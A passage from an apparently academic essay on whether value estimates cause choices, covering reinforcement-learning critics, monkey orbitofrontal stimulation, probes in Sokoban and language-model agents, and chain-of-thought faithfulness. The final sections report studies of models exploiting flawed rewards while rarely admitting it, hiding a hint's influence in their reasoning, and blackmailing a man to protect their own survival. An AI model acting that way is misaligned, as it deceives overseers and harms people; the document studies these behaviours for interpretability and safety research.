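$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

As before, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. If the delivery robot's estimate for a right turn is 4, and the turn earns it 10 and ends the trip, a step size of 0.1 raises the estimate to 4.6. The robot takes the turn with the higher estimate, except for some random turns while it is learning. A deep Q-network (DQN) works the same way, with a neural network in place of the table.

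Programs that search also use value estimates. If an engineer raised AlphaZero's estimates for the positions after a bishop move, its search would spend more time on those positions and the program would be more likely to make that move.

PPO works differently. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, describe its critic as an aid to learning that makes policy updates less noisy. As with the delivery robot, deleting the critic after training changes none of the system's choices. This holds even if the policy and the critic share the main body of one network, because removing the critic's output layer does not change the input to the policy's output layer.

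A critic can help train a policy even when its value estimates are badly wrong. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) compared critics' estimates with the returns that policies earned. For a simulated two-legged walker, the estimates were off by about 50 per cent. Yet agents trained with no baseline earned almost ten times less reward than those trained with a critic. In Dretske's terms, the critic's estimates were among the structuring causes of how the agents moved, though they never triggered a movement.

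*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) argues that policy-gradient methods need value for learning, even if they don't need it for acting. This claim may be too strong for the simplest rule, Williams's update, which also works with a baseline of zero. It then uses only the rewards received, with no stored estimate of expected reward. But agents trained without a baseline can do much worse.

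The choice of design also affects what a network learns to represent. Halvagal and colleagues trained two networks to find the goal in a maze with six successive forks, copied from a study of mice. The networks had the same structure up to the output layers, but one learned by DQN and the other by PPO. The DQN network's internal activity was similar at places in matching branches, which are equally good, while the PPO network's was similar at places that required the same move.

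The two kinds of similarity hardly overlap, since 30 per cent of pairs of places share a best move but only 2.4 per cent are equivalent in the maze. A third learner, which stores values like DQN but gathers experience as PPO does, gave the same pattern as DQN, so the difference seems to come from what the networks learn to output. PPO's critic also represented the values less accurately than DQN did. This suggests that PPO's network mainly tracks what to do rather than how good things are, though similar activity at two places doesn't establish which features of that activity produce the move.

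The policy might still contain some other ranking of its options. One way to look for such a ranking is to offer the system a choice it has never faced.

### Two learners with the same record

Suppose two learners choose between A and B on some trials and between C and D on others. A gives a reward of 1.0, B 0.8, C 0.5 and D 0.3. After training, both learners pick A over B, and C over D, 88 per cent of the time.

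One learner stores the four values. It chooses like MacDermott and colleagues' imperfect maximisers, by a rule known as "softmax". The rule's "temperature" is $1/\beta$, so a higher temperature makes choices more random. With a temperature of 0.1, the probability of picking A over B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.0-0.8)/0.1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

The other learner stores only a preference for each option, which is +1 for A and C and −1 for B and D. It uses the same rule with a temperature of 1, so the difference of 2 again gives 88 per cent. Policy-gradient training produces preferences like these. With two options, every update that raises one preference lowers the other by the same amount, so if both start at zero, they stay equal and opposite. The baseline removes whatever the two options have in common, including the high rewards of both A and B.

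| Choice | Learner that stores values | Learner that stores preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A, 88% | A, 88% |
| C or D | C, 88% | C, 88% |
| B or C | B, 95% | B, 12% |
| B or D | B, 99% | B, 50% |

The two learners' records are indistinguishable, but the learners usually choose differently when offered B against C. The learner that stores values picks B, which gives the larger reward. The learner that stores preferences usually picks C, because C was the better option in its original pair.

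More options make the loss of information worse. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, imagine four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for these actions. It always takes one of the best actions, but its weights do not distinguish the other 3-drop action from the 1-drop action.

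People sometimes choose like the learner that stores preferences. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), who taught people which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. After each choice, people saw the outcomes of both options. The experimenters then offered new pairings, including one between the option that won less often and the option that lost less often. People tended to pick the one that sometimes lost, although the one that sometimes won was clearly better. The option they picked had been the better one in its original pair, like C, while the other had been the worse one, like B.

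Value learning seems able to explain this if the learner stores how far each option's reward lies above or below the average for its pair. The averages are 0.9 and 0.4, so it stores +0.1 for A and C and −0.1 for B and D. With a temperature of 0.1, it picks B over C 12 per cent of the time, exactly as the learner with preferences does. Hayden and Niv say that value learning cannot explain this, which is right if the values are the average winnings of each option. But they allow that values adjusted to the range of options on offer can explain some other effects of context on choice.

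Longer training might distinguish between these explanations. The relative values would settle at +0.1 and −0.1, so this learner would keep picking A about 88 per cent of the time unless its temperature changed. A policy-gradient learner's preferences would keep growing until it almost always picked A.

In all these learners, though, a stored number causes the choice. If an engineer changes the preference for A from +1 to −3, the learner will mostly pick B. But it has no record of how much reward A brings. Its preferences still rank the options within a familiar pair. As with AlphaZero's move probabilities, we can ask whether this ranking is a judgement that A is better or just a strong tendency to pick A.

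### The case against values in the brain

Neuroscientists who study economic choice have usually assumed that the brain assigns a value to each option and then compares the values. Hayden and Niv doubt that it does this by default. They use "value" strictly, to mean a single number for an option's worth, on a scale that applies equally to food, money and rest and does not depend on what else is on offer. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they need to.

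Many ways of choosing don't require stored evaluations. Someone looking for a flat might compare the rents of all the flats, choose one if it is clearly the cheapest, and otherwise compare their sizes. When experimenters let people uncover information about options piece by piece, people tend to look at one attribute across all the options rather than everything about one option. Economists have long said that people choose *as if* they were comparing values. Milton Friedman likened this to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he knew geometry.

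One argument against stored values is that different ways of measuring someone's values give different answers. The answers should agree if the brain simply looked up a stored value. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when someone asks for them. People can even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which would be impossible if they were comparing fixed stored values.

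Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eye sockets, fire in proportion to the apparent value of an option. But in one early experiment on monkeys, neurons responded more strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse than when it was better. When monkeys see two offers in turn, activity during the second tends to reflect the difference between them, which looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. Some neurons also fire less as value rises, and most show no relation to it. In an experiment with only three options, neurons that encoded only which option was present would sometimes, by chance, fire most for the best option and least for the worst.

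Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that affects choices, including attention and arousal, will correlate with the inferred value. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice together should produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this.

Their alternative is that the brain learns policies directly, as an actor trained by a critic does. *Value-free reinforcement learning* (Bennett, Niv and Langdon, 2021) likewise proposes policy optimisation as a minimal model of how animals learn from the consequences of their actions. Some evidence from rats supports part of this view. In a task that separates learning from choosing, recordings and perturbations indicated that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex inform learning elsewhere in the brain, as a critic's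 would, and don't directly drive the choice.

An evaluation could, however, cause choices without meeting Hayden and Niv's definition, as one of their own examples shows. When a swarm of bees needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites. Each scout checks three or four of about twenty relevant features, judges them poorly, and signals to the others how good the site seems. The sites then compete for followers. No bee has the overall value of a site, but the scouts' signals are evaluations, and they help determine where the swarm goes. So the example counts against an exact value on a common scale much more than against the idea that evaluations cause choices.

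### Stimulating the neurons

Finding out whether value signals cause choices requires changing the signals. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* by passing small electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of three rhesus monkeys, two in each of two experiments. The monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The current was on in about half of the trials, in random order, which guards against something else affecting both the stimulation and the choice.

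In one experiment, the monkeys saw the offers one after the other. Across 29 sessions, a current of at least 100 microamps during the first offer consistently made them favour the second. In another 25 sessions, the same current during the second offer made them favour the first, and also made their choices more erratic. These effects faded with weaker currents. Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the current had disrupted how the monkeys valued whichever juice was on the screen, and that a current during the second offer had also disrupted how they compared the two.

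Disrupting a brain region can change choices for many reasons, so raising the value of one juice and predicting the result would be better evidence. This is difficult because neurons for the two juices are mixed together, so the same current reaches both kinds. Ballesta and colleagues solved this problem using the known fact that these neurons adapt their firing to cover the range of values on offer.

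Suppose the neurons for each juice fire between 0 and 20 times a second, and offers of juice A span 2 units of value while offers of juice B span 6. A current that adds 2 spikes a second to every neuron raises its firing by a tenth of its range. That is equivalent to adding 0.2 units to the value of A and 0.6 to the value of B, so the monkey should choose B more often. If A has the wider range instead, the same current should make the monkey choose A more often.

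They tested this in 97 sessions of about 500 trials each, applying a current of 50 microamps for one second while both offers were on the screen. From the monkeys' choices they calculated how much of juice B was worth one unit of juice A, with the current on and with it off. As predicted, the current shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range. The shift correlated with the difference in range in each monkey, but the correlation, at least 0.34, left most of the variation between sessions unexplained. In 33 cases the team ran two sessions back to back with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the amounts on offer, and the shift generally changed as the ranges did. The monkeys also responded faster with the current on, as they normally do when they choose something more valuable.

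This is much better evidence than a correlation between firing and choice, because few rival explanations predict that a current's effect will depend on the range of juice on offer. The current also reached neurons that encode which juice the monkey chose and how valuable the chosen juice was. But these neurons don't adapt to each juice's own range, so stimulating them should not have produced this pattern.

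The experiment gives less support to the idea that these neurons use a common scale of value. It worked only because the same number of extra spikes represented a larger increase in value for one juice than for the other. The increase also differed between sessions for the same juice. Some process must therefore take the range of values on offer into account before these signals can guide a choice between juices. So Ballesta and colleagues could be right that evaluations in this region cause choices, even if Hayden and Niv are right that its neurons don't carry a fixed value for each option.

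In a follow-up, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) tested where the brain compares the values. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, they acknowledge that a current of 125 microamps could have spread to nearby nerve fibres and disrupted a comparison happening elsewhere, so they used only 5 to 15 microamps. In 49 sessions with this current during the first offer, the monkeys' choices were no more erratic than usual. In 42 sessions with it during the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two, their choices became more erratic, but the relative value of the juices stayed about the same. The monkeys didn't make more errors, respond more slowly or fall back on habits such as always looking to one side.

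Experiments that silence the orbitofrontal cortex have produced conflicting results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) silenced the middle part in rats without changing how the rats chose between goods. The silencing worked, since it disrupted the same rats in another task. The group had earlier found that silencing the outer part didn't change such choices either. But in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) silenced the outer part in mice, and the animals' choices between juices became erratic.

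Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, say that animals don't need orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose values they have directly experienced. Perhaps some of Gardner and colleagues' rats had learned what to pick so well that they no longer needed to compare the options.

Switching a region off is also a different test from changing its signals. If an engineer disables a chess program's value estimate, the program may still play the same move by falling back on its policy, even if the estimate had determined the move before. So the results show that rats could choose without these signals, but not that the signals have no effect on choice when present.

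### Plans inside networks that play Sokoban

Experimenters can record and change every number inside an artificial network, which makes it easier to look for an evaluation that nobody built in. Sokoban is a good game for this. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2019 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network with a memory to play it, using a policy-gradient method with a critic. They gave the network no search procedure, yet it solved more levels when they let it run for a few extra steps before its first move.

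In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of this kind. They trained probes, which are simple models that read a quantity off a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes could recover much of the route before the player had moved, and the route improved as the network ran for longer. The researchers then added vectors taken from the probes to the network's activity, in effect writing in another route. The player usually followed it, even on levels where it was longer than the player's original route.

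In the same year, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of how such a network plans. The network extends possible routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a route hits an obstacle, negative values appear there and spread back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace them.

These negative values seem to be a crude evaluation. They mark part of a plan as bad, and the plan changes as a result. They are not estimates of reward and are unrelated to the critic's output. So although a policy trained with a critic doesn't use the critic when it acts, it may have learned some evaluation of its own.

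Bush and colleagues' result shows that the network's plans cause its moves, but it does not show what makes the network prefer one plan to another. When the researchers wrote in a longer route, the network followed it, although no ranking of the routes had led to that plan.

### Rankings that language models don't follow

Language models might also contain rankings. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for them in three open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. All three are small by current standards, and the Qwen models date from 2024.

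In Grid, one of two tasks, a model has 24 steps to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid, moving one square at a time. It can see only whether the four neighbouring squares are free, but its prompt lists every square it has already found to be free or blocked. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on 13 per cent of 1,400 maps, GPT-OSS on 55 per cent and the larger Qwen on 58 per cent. Many failures were loops in which a model alternated between the same two actions. The smaller Qwen did this at least once in 81 per cent of its runs.

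The other task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop in which a model has up to 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches an instruction. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase fits.

Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether the models failed to work out which action was better, or worked it out and didn't use it. For Grid, they calculated the shortest distance from each neighbouring square to the goal, treating unexplored squares as free. They trained a linear probe to predict the four distances from a model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had produced any words. For WebShop, they had the model continue 40 times from each of several possible clicks and averaged the rewards for each click. The probe had to predict which of two products led to the higher average.

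They then checked, one decision at a time, whether the model's choice was right and whether the probe's ranking was right.

| | Grid: model wrong, probe right | Grid: both wrong | WebShop: model wrong, probe right | WebShop: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 0.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 1.6% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

In Grid, when a model chose a wrong move, the probe ranked the right move highest in at least 95 per cent of cases. Models chose correctly while the probe was wrong in at most 1.8 per cent of Grid decisions and in 8.3 to 12.7 per cent of WebShop decisions. Luo and colleagues call this gap "value-policy dissociation".

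The Grid probe was right almost everywhere, whatever the model did, so the figures of 34 to 58 per cent are little more than the models' error rates. Strikingly, a simple probe could decode the right move from the activity of a model that was about to make the wrong one.

### Pushing the models towards the better action

If the models contained the ranking but didn't use it, strengthening it might change their choices. Luo and colleagues first steered each model along the probe's direction, changing its activity just enough to make the probe read a higher value for the better action. This had little effect at any layer. Larger pushes in the same direction worked at some layers, but not consistently.

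A probe can read a value from numbers that don't affect the choice. Suppose a network stores two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that both rise with an action's value, and its policy uses only $y$. If $x$ is less noisy, a probe will rely mainly on $x$. Shifting the stored numbers along the probe's direction then changes $x$, and therefore the probe's reading, but hardly affects $y$ or the choice.

Their other method, which they call Natural Value Transport, starts from how a model's activity changes when values change in the ordinary way. In Grid, they took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was free in one and blocked in the other. For each pair $i$, they recorded the change in the probe's four readings, $\Delta v_i$, and the change in the model's activity, $\Delta h_i$. They then fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the second from the first:

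$$B = \arg\min_B \sum_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2.$$

The last term keeps the entries of $B$ small. To favour an action, the researchers decide how the readings should change and use $B$ to calculate what to add to the activity. In the example with two numbers, suppose $x$ rises by 1 and $y$ by 2 whenever the value rises by 1. This method then adds to both numbers, so it changes the choice.

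These edits shifted the models' preferences towards the action that the probe favoured, mainly in the later layers. Random edits of the same size and scrambled versions of the learned edits did not do so consistently. Luo and colleagues then used a probe to pick the better action and used the learned edit to push the model towards it throughout a task.

| | Grid success, unsteered | Grid success, steered | WebShop reward, unsteered | WebShop reward, steered |
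|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 30% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 64% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 68% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

Every result improved, though some of the gains are small. GPT-OSS, for example, solved only six more of the 100 Grid maps with steering. The set-up also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the grid with the valid move that the probe ranked highest, so the probe may have corrected some moves without the edit. The smaller Qwen still failed on 70 maps, although its probe had ranked the right move highest nearly every time, so the edit seems to have passed on only part of the information that the probe could read.

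The learned edit is also a poor intervention on value. When a square changes from free to blocked, the model's representation of the map changes along with the distances to the goal, and the edit may reproduce both changes. It might therefore work by making a model act as if an obstacle were in its way, without using any ranking. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of prompt change may alter more than value, so the success of their edit doesn't show that a ranking can drive the models' choices. The probe's direction had only a weak effect, but the policy might still use a ranking that the probe detects only indirectly. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, pushing along the probes' directions was enough to redirect the player.

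### Whether the ranking belongs to the model

Luo and colleagues trained the probe to predict a quantity they chose, which in Grid is a distance they calculated. They grant that a model may measure value differently, so they test only whether the order of the actions is right.

The models probably represent something like the length of the real route to the goal. The value probe might instead have computed this distance from simpler facts, since the prompt states where the goal is and which squares are free or blocked, and another probe could read the status of single squares with at least 96 per cent accuracy. But a linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, which isn't enough to find shortest routes around obstacles in general. The researchers also tested squares from which a blocked route forces a detour, and there the value probe did far better than the simple rule of counting the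 rows and columns between a square and the goal.

Calling that length a value is a further claim. Someone can know that the pub is nearer than the library without thinking it better to go to the pub. Similarly, a model might represent the distances only as geography and choose its move in some other way, such as by repeating a recent pattern of moves. Its mistake would then be failing to form a judgement about what to do from the distances, rather than ignoring a judgement it had made.

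One could test this by telling a model to stay as far from the goal as possible and applying the same probe without retraining it. If the probe still ranked the nearest square highest, it would be measuring distance, but if its ranking reversed, it would be measuring something closer to how good each move was for the task.

The WebShop value is closer to an action value, because it is the reward a model can expect if it clicks on a product and then acts as it usually does. But the instruction describes the product wanted, and the number of words a product's description shared with the instruction was a strong guide to which product was better. So the probe, which was right about 80 per cent of the time, may partly have been detecting how well each product matched the instruction.

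The researchers measured all the activity before a model wrote anything. GPT-OSS then reasoned briefly before it acted, so its ranking at the end of the prompt could have changed by the time it chose. To call the result akrasia, we would have to know that the ranking was the model's own and that the model still had that ranking when it acted against it.

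## Whether the reasons a system states are the causes of its choice

An agent can give a sincere and sensible reason for its choice and still be wrong about the cause. Davidson's poisoner, for example, had two motives and named one, but she had acted on the other. Asking for reasons is still easier than searching an agent's internal activity for a ranking, since people usually have an answer ready and many language models write out their reasons before they act.

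### How people explain their own choices

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of such mistakes in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices, so position seems to have mattered. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have had an effect.

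These shoppers may still have been ready to act on their judgements. Someone who looks along the row and ends up thinking that the last pair is the best would probably buy it because she thinks so, even though she is mistaken about what led her to think it. The stockings are therefore evidence about what causes judgements, but they are little evidence of whether judgements cause choices.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves by applying common-sense theories about what usually influences a judgement. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application from a woman called Jill. They varied the facts in the file, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview. Readers rated Jill and said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such facts would influence a reader. The readers' reports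 closely matched these guesses, and for most of the ratings neither matched the real influences. The readers' reports were more accurate for ratings of Jill's intelligence, where the guesses were also right.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found that people sometimes explained choices they had not made. Each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked for reasons. On three trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed at the time on only 13 per cent of these trials. Including those who later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Participants noticed more often when they had unlimited time to look, but no more often when the two faces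 were less alike.

Many participants explained why they preferred the face in the swapped photo. One said he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any, so earrings can't be why he chose her. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". They found that people's explanations were about as confident, detailed and emotional on the swapped trials as on the ordinary ones. A confident and detailed explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone remembers why they made a choice.

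A true memory and an invention can sound alike, so the experiment doesn't show that people always make up their reasons afterwards. The experimenters also intervened only after the choice. A participant may have found the first face more attractive, pointed to it for that reason, and then lost track of which face it was. To test whether his judgement caused him to point, they would have had to change the judgement beforehand, as Ballesta and colleagues tried to do with monkeys.

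In a later study, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had accepted the wrong face tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. So an explanation invented after one choice may help cause the next, although just believing they had chosen the face may be enough.

### A language model that settles before it says so

A reasoning model writes its reasons before it acts, so those reasons could cause its actions. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how choices form in GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step, its input showed the whole grid and whether it was carrying the key, but not its earlier moves. It then reasoned in text, typically for about 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words), and chose a direction.

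The researchers tested which move the model favoured partway through by cutting the text off, adding words that forced an immediate answer, and recording the probability of each of the four moves. They did this at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions. The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the text and 0.92 in the last quarter. The favoured move changed six times on average, and in the median decision the last change came 49 per cent of the way through.

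In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a concluding sentence that named the final move. The forced answers had settled before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens.

It would be too strong to say that the model had already decided and was hiding its decision. Okcu and colleagues could identify when the model had settled on a move only by looking back over the whole text. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the favoured move later changed at least once in about 9 per cent of cases.

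The researchers next changed the text. In one experiment, they combined the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The move that went with the reasoning then had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they had cut the reasoning, while the move that went with the grid had only 0.13 to 0.17. In another experiment, they added a sentence saying that, on another look at the grid, the model's second choice was the correct move. This flipped most choices, though fewer when the model already leaned strongly towards the move it would otherwise have made.

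| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Choices that switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the favoured move in only 9.6 per cent of cases, so the text can cause the choice. But the added sentence gave no reason for the move it named, and the model had to answer immediately after it. With more reasoning before answering, the model might have detected the mistake.

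Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues changed the activity over the last 12 tokens before the forced answer, from which they could predict fairly well how decided the model was. When they steered this activity towards a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as when they steered it equally hard in a random direction. When they replaced all the activity over those tokens with activity from a decision that favoured another move, the model switched to that move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

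We can't conclude that only the text matters, because text affects a model through the activity it produces. The model could also still draw on everything it had written before those 12 tokens. And a good place to read how decided a model is may be a bad place to change what it has decided, since these are different properties. Okcu and colleagues claim only that the edits they tried gave them little control.

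### Values inferred from the choices they explain

The "belief-action gap" measures how far a model's move falls short of the best move according to its own beliefs and values. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the model thinks it is in situation $s$, as estimated by probes, and let $g(s,a)$ be how much it values the situation that move $a$ would lead to. The gap for a move $a$ is

$$R = \max_{b} \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,b) - \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a).$$

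Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.6 to one square and 0.4 to another. Moving up is worth 4 from the first square and 1 from the second. Moving right is worth 2 from the first and 5 from the second. The expected value is 2.8 for up and 3.2 for right, so a model that moves up has a gap of 0.4.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 for moves that the researchers forced before reasoning and 0.27 for moves the model made after reasoning. The probes' estimates of the model's position became less precise with reasoning. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring a model's actions into line with its beliefs without making its picture of the grid more precise.

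The researchers got these values by fitting an imperfect maximiser to the model's moves, so the values can't be independent evidence of what caused those moves. They also don't predict the moves well. In situations left out of the fitting, they predicted the model's move 29 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. The researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the second set fitted the moves better.

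In a related experiment, they fitted the values to the best moves instead of the model's own, and accuracy rose from 45 to 96 per cent. So the model's activity predicts the best move much better than it predicts the move the model makes, similar to Luo and colleagues' value-policy dissociation. In three cases the model walked into a wall, although when asked separately it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

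The model's answers to factual questions also rarely changed between right and wrong when its favoured move changed. At successive points in the reasoning, the researchers asked the model six questions about its situation, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The favoured move changed 682 times, but at least one answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. We should therefore be slow to accept that the model changed its move because it had just noticed a wall, even if the text around the change gives that reason.

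### Whether the later reasoning is decorative

If a system settles on a choice halfway through its reasoning, the second half may have no effect on that choice. Researchers usually test this by shortening or altering the reasoning text. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts that Tamera Lanham and colleagues did so with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it.

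Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning, using questions in mathematics, logic and science that the models could not answer without reasoning. A single sentence usually took the model from little confidence to its final answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. It came 43 to 68 per cent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the set of questions, but only 13 to 23 per cent of the way through for one of Google's Gemma models. Okcu and colleagues found a more gradual change in GPT-OSS-20B, so how sharp the change is probably depends on the task.

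Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the jump "epiphenomenal". To compare the effects of the steps before and after the jump, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning about competition mathematics. They either kept only the text up to the jump and changed numbers there, or kept the whole text and changed numbers after the jump.

| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the jump | Same answer, changes after it |
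|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but changing half of the later numbers still altered more than a quarter of the answers. The later text is therefore not a true epiphenomenon, because changing an epiphenomenon would make no difference. It usually seems to be redundant, though errors in it can still change the answer. Scalena and colleagues also warn that these steps may have effects their test doesn't measure, such as helping the model with later questions.

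How much of a model's reasoning is for show also depends on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: using a probe, forcing the model to answer at that point, and having a second model read the text so far. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, the first two methods often identified the final answer long before the second model could. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe indicated over 90 per cent confidence from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but less closely together for GPT-OSS-120B.

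Sentences in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were about half as common in answers where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, so they tend to indicate real uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between these sentences and shifts in the probe's reading, so we can't say in general whether writing "wait" is a cause or an effect of a model changing its mind.

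Forcing an answer can also fail to show what a sentence does. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model starts out towards 20, then in its thirteenth sentence turns to converting the number to decimal. If we force an answer at that point, the model gets it wrong because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

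Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. With the sentence, the model was much more likely to end up with 19. They analysed 20 pieces of reasoning from one model this way, and found that sentences that made plans or expressed doubts had more influence than sentences that did calculations. The sample is small, but the example shows that a model can take the decisive step before its forced answer changes.

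### Text that moves a choice and misreports the reason

Even when a model's reasoning determines its answer, the reasoning may not mention what led the model to that answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with flawed rewards. It learned to exploit the flaws almost every time, but in five of the six tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

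Both models are old now, and there is some dispute about what the omissions mean. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This claim is easier to assess once we know how a hint affects the answer. The hint might work by changing what the model writes, or it might affect the answer without going through the text, in which case the text would merely accompany the answer.

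In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how a hint affects a model's reasoning when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They gave 40 questions, each with a hint from a professor, to a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and had the model continue from the first part of that reasoning 100 times. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have influenced many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. The model wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when the hint was present.

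Suppose that a model picks option B 20 per cent of the time without a hint and 70 per cent of the time with one. If we give it the reasoning it wrote under the hint, but not the hint, it picks B 60 per cent of the time. Then 40 of the 50 percentage points come through the text, so the considerations in the text are causes of the model's answer. But the model wrote down those considerations, and not the ones against B, because of the hint. A reader of the text would learn which arguments to rebut, but not that removing the hint might have been enough to change the answer. The shoppers with the stockings may have been in the same position, if they picked the last pair because they thought it was better made.

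Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose CVs differed only in names chosen to suggest sex and ethnicity. Some considerations the model wrote down, such as that an applicant was overqualified, pushed it towards rejection. The applicant's name affected which considerations it wrote down, and this helps to explain its biased decisions.

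A stated reason can also have little effect even when the text around it matters. In a scenario that other researchers designed, an AI agent can blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair. Some models that blackmail him write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". If such a sentence is deleted, the model may make the same point again later, so Macar and colleagues had four models rewrite their reasoning repeatedly until the idea stayed out. Removing talk of survival hardly changed what the models did, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

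They suggest that the talk of survival is a rationalisation. This may be right, but if something else in the model inclines it to protect itself, removing every sentence about survival would not remove that. It could still shape the plan without appearing in the text, just as the professor's hint did.

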